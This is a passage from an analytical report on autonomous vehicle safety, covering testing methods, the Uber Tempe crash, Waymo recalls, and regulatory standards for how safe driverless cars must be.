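This rule is circular if road driving is the only evidence. Suppose p_max is one crash per 300,000 miles, about the rate of police-reported crashes for US cars, and δ is 5%. By the rule of three, the developer needs 900,000 miles without a crash to show that the policy meets the limit, but may not drive any of them until it has shown this.

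### Loosening the circle

Simulators and closed tracks can reveal a very dangerous policy before a car uses it on public roads, but they are not enough on their own. A safety driver, a trained person ready to take over, reduces the risk of a trial without changing the software. If the car would crash once in 20,000 miles on its own, and the driver fails to prevent one crash in 50, the trial averages one crash per million miles. That is within the limit, although the software alone would crash 15 times as often as the limit allows.

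A developer can also work outwards in small steps from conditions it knows to be safe. Suppose a car on a track stops 6 metres short of a dummy at 20 miles per hour, and engineers are confident that each extra mile per hour adds at most 1 metre to the stopping distance. They can try 25, because at least 1 metre should remain. If the car then stops 2 metres short, the next step is 26. This works only if the engineers are right about the 1 metre and the risk changes gradually. Moving from city streets to freeways isn't a small step, because the car meets new kinds of scene, such as a lane closed off with cones at night.

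### Closed tracks and silent testing

On a closed track, engineers can repeat a dangerous scene exactly and measure how the car senses, brakes and steers, with dummies in place of people. Virtual traffic, as at Mcity, gives the car more to respond to. But the engineers choose the scenes, so track tests don't show how often each one occurs on real roads or which ones the engineers have forgotten.

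In silent testing, also called shadow mode, new software runs in a car that a person or an older version of the software is driving. The new software receives the same sensor data and works out what it would do, but its commands never reach the brakes or steering, so it adds no danger however bad it is. Engineers study the moments when it disagrees with the person or software in control. If there is one serious disagreement per 1,000 miles, a million miles provides 1,000 of them, while an average US car has about three police-reported crashes in that distance.

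Silent testing is a good way to check perception. A cyclist does the same thing whether or not the software notices them, so engineers can check each detection against other sensors or the next few seconds of the recording. Silent testing is also good for catching decisions that are wrong whatever happens next, such as driving past a school bus with its stop arm out. It is much weaker for evaluating decisions that depend on how other people react.

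### What a log leaves out

Suppose the car is behind the slow van again, with an oncoming car 250 metres away. The software in control stays in lane, and the log shows the oncoming car going past about seven seconds later. The new software, running silently, would have pulled out. Whether that would have been safe depends partly on the oncoming driver. Overtaking would have been harmless if she was watching the road and ready to brake, but it might have caused a head-on collision if she was reading a message. The log is the same in both cases because nothing required her to brake, so no calculation that uses only the log can tell them apart.

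More logs help only if they include the action in question. The standard method, off-policy evaluation, again uses importance sampling. It weights each logged outcome by π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s), the probability that the new policy would take action a in situation s, divided by the probability that the old one would. Suppose that in a given situation the old policy overtakes 1% of the time and the new one 50%. Each logged overtake then gets a weight of 50. In 10,000 logged instances of that situation there are only about 100 overtakes, and even if all of them ended well, the crash rate per overtake could be as high as 3%. If the old policy never overtakes, the denominator is zero and the method fails.

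Logged overtakes can also mislead because drivers choose when to make them. If human drivers mostly pulled out after an oncoming driver flashed her lights to let them through, and the log doesn't record the flash, overtaking looks safer than it would be for a policy that ignores such signals. A developer can fill these gaps with a simulated driver who reacts, but the safety estimate then depends on the simulator.

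### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, to prevent violent reactions to false alarms,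 and was relying on the operator to step in.

The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's impairment and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors.

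A safety driver can therefore make a trial safe, but only while paying attention, which is harder when the software is good. If the software would crash once in 1,000 miles and an alert driver misses one danger in 1,000, the trial has one crash per million miles. If the software becomes 20 times safer but the driver, with so little to do, now misses one danger in 50, the trial still has one crash per million miles. A developer that counts on a low miss rate has to measure it, for example with a camera that records how often the driver looks away.

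British trial rules depend heavily on the driver or operator. The government's code of practice on automated vehicle trialling allows tests on any public road, with no minimum mileage, as long as the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and a driver or operator, inside or outside it, is "ready, able, and willing to resume control". The operator in Tempe was able to take control but was not ready to do so.

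### Permits and staged release

California regulates in stages, with separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment, which includes carrying the public for a fare. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, as revised in 2026, requires a company to drive its driverless cars 50,000 miles on public roads under a driverless testing permit, throughout the intended operating domain, before deploying them. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one.

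The application must include a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. For a driverless car, the company must also report its test mileage and the past year's collisions, braking events and immobilisations (when the car got stuck). It must certify that the car can't drive itself outside its operating domain. To change the approved operating limits, the company needs an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles.

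Driving these distances can reveal only very unsafe cars. An average human-driven car has about an 85% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a police-reported crash, and a car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 19% chance. Over 25,000 miles, the less safe car's chance of avoiding such a crash rises to 43%. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from the safety case and from what happens after release.

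California's 2026 revision strengthened that later supervision. The state can now limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it drives, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must answer it within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*.

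Waymo operates in 15 US cities and expands through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In California, expanding a service area can require two approvals. A letter from Huneycutt (2026), of the state's Public Utilities Commission, addresses Waymo's request to update its passenger safety plan after the DMV approved driverless service in more of the state. The request also covered a new vehicle model.

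Deploying cars in stages limits harm less than it may seem to. By the rule of three, after n miles without a crash, the next n miles could still bring three crashes on average, whether n is a thousand or a million. The advantage of a small fleet is that the developer can stop it after the first crash. If 100,000 cars share a fault, many of them may crash before anyone understands the first crash.

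### What Waymo's recalls reveal about the specification

A fault in a fleet's shared software leads to a recall of the whole fleet, even if the fix is a software download. Since late 2025, Waymo has announced five recalls over how its cars behave in particular situations.

| Scene | Date | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | Filed 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
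| Flooded roads | Filed 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Interim limits on where and when cars drive |
| Freeway construction zones | Decided 8 June 2026 | 3,871 | Software update, 16–29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | Filed 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving until Waymo has a fix |
| Officers directing traffic by hand | Filed 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update, completed 6 November 2026 |

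The school-bus fault came mainly from how the software ranked its priorities. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the cars already had features to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software classified some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and those cars drove past the bus's flashing lights or extended stop arm. The cars were already yielding to the bus, so the software had presumably identified it. But the software ranked keeping out of the way above staying stopped, and the later update reversed that order.

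Stopped school buses aren't a rare scene either. The fault had been harmless until a change elsewhere in the software exposed it, which supports Mobileye's warning about relying on old test miles after the code changes. Silent testing could probably have caught it, because the old software would have stayed behind the bus while the new software issued a command to move off, and moving off would be wrong however other people reacted.

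The problem continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus, so a policy trained to imitate the surrounding traffic would have learned to pass it too.

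In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing happened after the update (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

The cause of the construction-zone entries is unclear from the record. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), again submitted by Waymo, describes 13 entries. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars didn't recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them, which is a perception fault. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones of a closed lane. Waymo attributes these to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize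 the construction zone". It left the form's field for the cause blank. The update addressed both possibilities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, so even a successful fix wouldn't have shown which explanation was right.

The update wasn't successful. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and its cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Without the freeway mileage for each period, nobody outside the company can tell whether the update reduced the rate. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo has continued to test there with people behind the wheel. This returns its freeway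 software to an earlier stage.

The flooding recall is easier to classify. In April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, but drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Because the car detected the hazard but responded too weakly, the fault was in the objective or in the rules that applied it. Waymo's interim remedy shrank the operating domain by keeping cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, which protects people but leaves the faulty decision unchanged.

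Interference with emergency crews has more than one cause. The hand-signal recall followed a collision in May at an intersection where police were directing traffic. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that the car stopped at the line when an officer told it to. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that something then blocked the car's view of the officer. The car had perceived the signal correctly, but its software apparently lacked a rule that human drivers follow, which is that an instruction to stop still applies when a lorry hides the person who gave it.

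The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that on 6 November a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove on the shoulder. This is a better candidate for a rare scene, since few drivers meet a rolling roadblock. But the published accounts don't show whether the car failed to recognise the roadblock or recognised it and tried to pass anyway.

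Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus and closed-lane events. Most of these drives would therefore have counted as perfect under a reward function or safety record based only on crashes. Waymo's own monitoring, police citations, school-bus cameras and other drivers' videos revealed the faults. A developer that wants to learn from deployment has to record broken rules and obstructed crews as well as collisions, and decide beforehand which of them matter.

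### People who never agreed to take part

If companies learn about their automated cars by deploying them, deployment is partly an experiment, and many of the people exposed to it never agreed to take part. Passengers choose to ride, but a child boarding a school bus or a road worker behind a row of cones has no such choice. Nobody can easily refuse to share a street with an automated car, whereas a patient can refuse to join a medical trial.

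Learner drivers already impose this kind of risk on pedestrians who never agreed to it, and the public accepts this through laws on licences and supervision. This collective consent is only a limited precedent for California's permits, because one learner's bad habit affects one car, while a software fault can reach thousands of cars in the same week. Collective consent also means little if the people most exposed can't withdraw it. After 19 incidents, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children were being picked up and dropped off. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. The incident of 12 January happened during one of those periods, at 7:55 on a Monday morning, while the bus was loading students.

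The main reply is that delay also leads to deaths, and those victims haven't consented either. Human drivers were involved in nearly all of the 39,254 US road deaths in 2024. If automated cars caused 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers and could do a tenth of all driving, each year of delay would mean about 785 more deaths. A rule that banned every trial with any risk to bystanders would keep those cars off the road permanently, because their makers could never finish testing them.

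This is a strong argument against a general ban, but it assumes that the cars are safer, which is part of what the trials are meant to establish. It also does little to justify continuing a particular service with a known fault. At the 2025 death rate, ten million miles of human driving lead to about 0.11 deaths on average. Replacing ten million miles of Waymo's freeway trips with human driving would therefore add about 0.11 expected deaths, even if Waymo's cars would never have killed anyone. Suspending service near schools for an hour or two a day would add even fewer.

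If a pause slows learning, it also makes everyone who would benefit from the finished system wait longer. But the developer can keep learning during the pause by testing silently or with attentive drivers. These tests can't show how the car performs with nobody at the wheel, so the developer eventually has to expose the public to the risk of driverless testing again. The people near the cars have a fair claim to know beforehand what evidence will justify that exposure and what result will stop the trial.

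## How safe the objective must require the car to be

A developer needs values for the crash penalty r, the permitted crash rate p_max and the pass mark in a simulation, but none of the methods described so far produces them. These values depend on a standard of acceptable risk, and there are at least five candidate standards.

### Five standards

A positive risk balance requires that the cars cause no more casualties than human drivers would have caused on the same trips. In 2017, a German ethics commission proposed this as a condition for licensing automated cars, according to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). The standard doesn't specify how large the improvement should be. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 finding by Liu and others that people might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly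 accept only cars a hundred times as safe.

A car that is as safe as a competent and careful driver must be safer than the human average, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or texting. A regulator can apply this standard to the overall casualty rate or to each crash, by comparing the car with a reference driver.

The third standard, risk reduced as far as reasonably practicable, comes from British workplace law. A developer must take every measure that reduces risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Reaching a fixed level of safety is not enough to meet this standard, since even a very safe car fails if the developer has not made a cheap improvement that was available.

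Absence of unreasonable risk has two meanings in practice. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, which is nearly the same as a positive risk balance. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes US recalls as dealing with a specific defect that somebody has identified and can repair, so a car that crashes more than others for no reason anyone can find doesn't get recalled.

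The fifth standard is a fixed target, such as Mobileye's one death per billion hours of driving, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. At 30 miles per hour, the US death rate for 2025 works out to 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 330 times the target.

### A fleet that halves deaths

Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. A less extreme version makes it easier to compare the standards. Suppose a fleet drives 10 billion miles a year and kills 55 people, where human drivers would kill 110 over the same distance. Five of the 55 are road workers who were crouching to paint lines in broad daylight. The cars didn't recognise them as people and hit them without braking. Human drivers would have killed nobody in this way.

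| Standard | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Pass | 55 deaths instead of 110 |
| Competent and careful driver, on average | Unclear | Depends on how many people careful drivers would have killed |
| Competent and careful driver, crash by crash | Fail | A careful driver would have seen the workers |
| As far as reasonably practicable | Fail, if a repair is affordable | Five avoidable deaths a year |
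| No unreasonable risk, EU definition | Pass | Overall risk is lower than with human drivers |
| No unreasonable risk, as in US recalls | Fail | The cars have a specific defect |
| 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour | Fail | The rate is 1.65 × 10⁻⁷ at 30 mph |

The fixed target allows this fleet one death every three years, and the fleet fails because it exceeds that limit, regardless of who dies. If the cars killed one crouching road worker every four years and nobody else, they would meet the target despite the same defect.

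Reasonable practicability is the only one of these standards that considers the expense and harm of the alternatives. At the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation assigns to a death, preventing five deaths a year is worth $58 million, so the standard clearly requires a $20 million repair. It does not clearly require withdrawing the fleet until the repair is ready, because the human drivers who replaced it would kill people at twice the rate. Keeping the cars away from roadworks in the meantime would cost little and protect the workers.

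A thought experiment by Koopman shows the opposite pattern. Suppose every car in a city drives exactly as well as an average 18-year-old. The cars have no specific fault to repair, so they pass the recall test. But 18-year-olds crash more than older drivers, and most drivers are older, so the roads could become more dangerous. A car can meet either the recall test or the positive risk balance without meeting the other, so a regulator who wants both kinds of protection has to require both.

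### What the law requires

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and monitor their cars after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also show that the car poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, which combines two of the five standards.

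The vote didn't bring the rules into force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, Regulation 185 counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object within six months, by the end of January 2027. The law firm Bennett Jones explains in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the companion rule, Global Technical Regulation 26, has no legal effect in Canada until the government writes it into domestic law. The firm adds that cars may not rely on software that modifies itself through real-time learning. A developer can still use driving data, but has to retrain the policy outside the car and release it as an update.

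The UN rules set no maximum death rate. They rely on a safety case rather than a single performance threshold, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out. A Japanese official who presented the drafts in March explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

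There is also no single agreed definition of the competent and careful driver. In May Britain proposed guidance asking manufacturers to explain how they apply the idea, either with a reference driver or by judging the car's behaviour (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026)). A related proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on the competent and careful driver, adds that no single approach is presumed better. Xiao and colleagues found that the choice of reference driver changes which crashes count as avoidable, so this would leave developers a good deal of freedom.

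The EU regulation lets manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, but a footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on European accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk. The fleet that halved deaths would have 1.65 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is above the suggested figure, but it would meet the regulation's definition of reasonable risk if its roads were as dangerous as American ones. An amendment this March, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), did not change the footnote.

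The same regulation has much firmer numbers for particular situations. At up to 60 km/h, a car must not hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at 5 km/h or less. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

v_rel/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v_rel is the closing speed, β is the car's braking (6 m/s² for most cars), ρ is a response time of 0.1 seconds and τ is the 0.3 seconds that the brakes take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 10 m/s this is 1.08 seconds, or a gap of 10.8 metres, measured when the other vehicle is 30 centimetres into the lane. The competent driver in UN Regulation 157 needs 1.15 seconds just to start braking, so here the EU already holds cars to what a machine can do.

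Another of its provisions forbids the car from giving the lives of people outside it less protection than those of its passengers, which seems to rule out moving closer to a cyclist to spare four passengers a slight risk. The 2026 amendment requires a car that parks itself, at no more than 30 km/h, to avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in its path. Such a strict requirement is realistic only because the car can stop within a few metres.

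China's standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers both robotaxis and cars with a human backup. Manufacturers will have to ensure that automated systems match the safety of human drivers, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles*. As reported, the requirement is relative to human drivers rather than a specific crash rate. China's delegate to the UN talks said the rule is based on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions.

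The United States has no federal standard for how an automated car must drive, but NHTSA is working on one. Stillman reported in July, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, that the agency plans to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them before President Trump's term ends. Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. NHTSA (2026) also sought public comment on the UN draft, partly to inform any future US rules.

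Tests with clear pass marks are easier to enforce than a safety case, which an official has to judge. But a developer who knows the tests can train for them, and a few passes, like the Tesla's at Mcity, don't rule out a high failure rate. Although a competency test can reveal that a car doesn't stop for school buses, it can't show that the car kills fewer people than human drivers do.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for a statement of safety principles, which must aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers, again a comparison without a figure. Koopman and Widen note that in 2022 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, also recommended against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. Such a shift does not show up in a total casualty count.

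### What the deployed fleets have shown

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, found in a study published this year that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, according to Streetsblog. Waymo also compared its cars with human drivers, using its own data on the cars, and estimates that they avoided 841 injuries in 271 million miles.

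A 68% drop in crashes also means fewer deaths, unless the remaining crashes are more than three times as deadly as those of human drivers (1/0.32 is about 3.1). This seems unlikely for city driving at moderate speeds, though a fault that makes a car hit people without braking would raise the number of deaths per crash. Waymo has tried a more detailed method of predicting deaths from less severe crashes. Koopman and Widen warn that any such prediction could fail if a defective update caused a cluster of severe crashes before the company could reverse it.

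There have still been too few deaths to tell whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the 2025 US rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. If the motorcyclist killed in September 2025 is the only death in Waymo's record over that distance, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of deaths runs from 0.03 to 5.6. Waymo's death rate could therefore be anywhere from 99% lower than the human rate to 87% higher. This comparison assumes that the national rate is a fair benchmark for the streets where Waymo drives.

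Choosing a fair benchmark is difficult for any kind of crash. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest, according to Koopman and Widen. The average human-driven car in their example is also 12 years old and lacks the safety equipment of a new robotaxi. They describe a hypothetical fleet with 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, all because its cars have automatic emergency braking. The self-driving software is more dangerous than a person driving the same car would be, but the braking hides this, an effect they call a risk subsidy. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an old car still gets the whole improvement, but a developer who wants to know whether the software drives well has to compare it with people driving equally good cars.

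Crash counts also leave out faults that don't end in a crash, such as Waymo's failures to stop for school buses. Streetsblog gives vehicles that block bike lanes as another example.

### Koopman's case against relying on the average

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts that automated cars should cause no more harm overall than human drivers. He argues that this isn't enough:

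1. It matters who gets hurt and how, as well as how many.
2. Total harm can fall while the risk to one group rises, or while cars keep making a mistake that a competent driver wouldn't make.
3. A single weighted score allows an improvement for one group to compensate for harm to another.
4. Each concern therefore needs its own threshold, and a car is acceptable only if it meets all of them.

To support the second premise, he imagines that annual road deaths in the United States fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but that all 10,000 are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. He also imagines that wealthy passengers face no risk in robotaxis, while the risk to pedestrians triples. Total deaths would still fall by almost half, based on the 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022.

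His thresholds rule out a substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, unrepaired defects of the kind that lead to a recall, breaking road rules without good reason, and any behaviour for which a human driver would lose their licence. He also wants the cars to avoid crashes as well as a competent commercial driver would, whoever is to blame. The last threshold concerns the whole transport system, because if robotaxis draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are safer, total deaths could rise even if each robotaxi is safer than the car it replaces.

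Much of Koopman's essay predicts how the public will react to such outcomes. The prediction may well be right, but it doesn't show that the public would be right to prefer 40,000 deaths to 10,000. The example of the pedestrians gives a better reason. They would bear more risk and get nothing in return, which is also the cyclist's complaint about adding up expected harm.

The fourth premise is more doubtful. Under Koopman's definition, a design that fails one threshold is unacceptable however well it does on the others. Applied strictly to the fleet that hit the road workers, this would take the cars off the road, and about 55 more people would die for every year the repair took. Koopman could reply that the company should have found the fault earlier, and that it can usually avoid withdrawing the whole fleet by restricting where the cars drive. I think this reply succeeds for roadworks, floods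 and school buses. It wouldn't help with a fault that could appear anywhere, such as failing to recognise people in dark clothing.

Some of his thresholds are also much harder to check than others. Americans drive roughly 430 million miles for each pedestrian they kill. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 1.3 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that it doesn't increase that risk, which is nearly five times Waymo's total. For road workers or children near school buses, it would need far more. A developer can't show that it meets such a threshold by counting deaths before release, but it can show that its cars stop for buses and recognise people who are crouching. Thresholds for behaviour are therefore the ones that can protect small groups in practice.

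### The case for early deployment

The opposing argument also starts from the average:

1. Human drivers kill about 39,000 people a year in the United States.
2. Automated cars that are even slightly safer would prevent some of those deaths now.
3. The cars will improve at least as quickly on the road as they would if companies held them back.
4. A death prevented this year matters as much as one prevented later.

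One argument for deploying early is that more people die each year we wait for better cars. Koopman and Widen trace a popular version to a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, which they read as recommending deployment once the cars are 10% safer than human drivers. They distinguish this from a bolder argument that would accept more deaths at first in return for fewer later. The bolder argument also needs a premise about how much risk may be imposed on present road users for the benefit of future ones. Those put at risk may include people outside the car, such as Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by a test vehicle.

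The size of the benefit depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose automated cars could take over a tenth of US driving, either now with 10% fewer deaths or in five years with 75% fewer. Starting now would save about 390 lives a year, or 1,960 over the five years. The better cars would save about 2,940 a year. If starting early caused a scandal that kept all automated cars off the road for more than eight months after the better ones were ready, it would lead to more deaths than it prevented. If experience with the early cars made the better ones ready eight months sooner, the benefit would double.

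Nobody can measure that effect in advance. Koopman thinks visible, avoidable faults will turn the public against the technology, and the suspension of Waymo's freeway service shows that faults can at least set a company back. But the faults were found because the cars were on the road.

The second premise also has a practical problem, because a 10% improvement in the death rate is too small to detect before deployment. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, detecting it would take well over 11 billion miles of driving. A regulator who wanted to follow the rule would have to rely on injury data, simulation and a safety case, all of which leave room for an error larger than 10%.

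Koopman and the advocates of deployment at 10% both want cars to be at least as safe as human drivers on average. They disagree about what else a company must do before deploying them. The case for early deployment is strongest against conditions that would take billions of miles of driving to check.

### From a death rate to a gap in oncoming traffic

Suppose a developer accepts the EU's suggested limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and wants to know when its car may overtake the slow van. The limit doesn't directly determine this, and each step towards an answer requires another assumption. All the shares and frequencies below are invented.

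| Assumption | Resulting limit |
|---|---|
| The EU figure applies to the whole system | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour |
| Other road users' mistakes account for four-fifths of the deaths | 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the car's own mistakes |
| Overtaking may use a tenth of what remains | 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| The car overtakes on a two-lane road once in ten hours | 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per overtake |
| One overtaking collision in ten kills somebody | 2 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per overtake |

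The car may therefore crash in at most one in five million overtakes. The one-in-a-million risk from the start of this report would be five times too high.

To apply this as a hard constraint, the developer must know how the risk varies with the gap. In an earlier example, the chance of a crash was one in 100,000 with the nearest oncoming car 300 metres away and one in a million at 400 metres. If the risk keeps falling tenfold every 100 metres, it reaches one in five million at about 470 metres. The software's rule is then "overtake when the road is clear for 470 metres".

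The developer could use a crash penalty instead. If a completed overtake earns one point and waiting earns nothing, a penalty of five million points makes the car refuse any overtake with a risk above one in five million. If an overtake is worth 50 cents, this puts the cost of a death at $25 million, about twice the US government's figure. The penalty is also stricter than necessary, because a car that refuses every overtake above the limit will have an average risk below it. A smaller penalty could bring the average up to the limit, but to choose one, the developer must know how often each size of gap occurs.

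Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. The developer can count overtakes in its own logs, and crash records give some idea of how often head-on collisions kill. The tenth allotted to overtaking is a choice, and the developer could allot more if its car took less risk at junctions. The four-fifths set aside for other people's mistakes depends on how the developer treats blame. If it counted only crashes caused by its own car towards the limit, the whole 10⁻⁷ would be available for them. The permitted risk would then rise to one in a million, and the car could pull out at 400 metres.

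The choice of units also affects how strict the objective is. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is one death in 300 million miles. For a taxi that averages 15 miles per hour in city traffic, it is one in 150 million, so the same limit allows the slower car twice as many deaths over the same distance.

The relation between gap and risk is the hardest to establish. Confirming the overall limit by the rule of three would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 miles per hour. Confirming the limit for overtaking would take 15 million overtakes without a collision, or 150 million hours of driving at one overtake every ten hours. Dividing the overall limit among manoeuvres gives engineers limits they can design for, but each takes longer to check on the road than the whole. For the 470-metre gap, the developer has to rely on a simulator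 and its assumptions about how oncoming drivers react.
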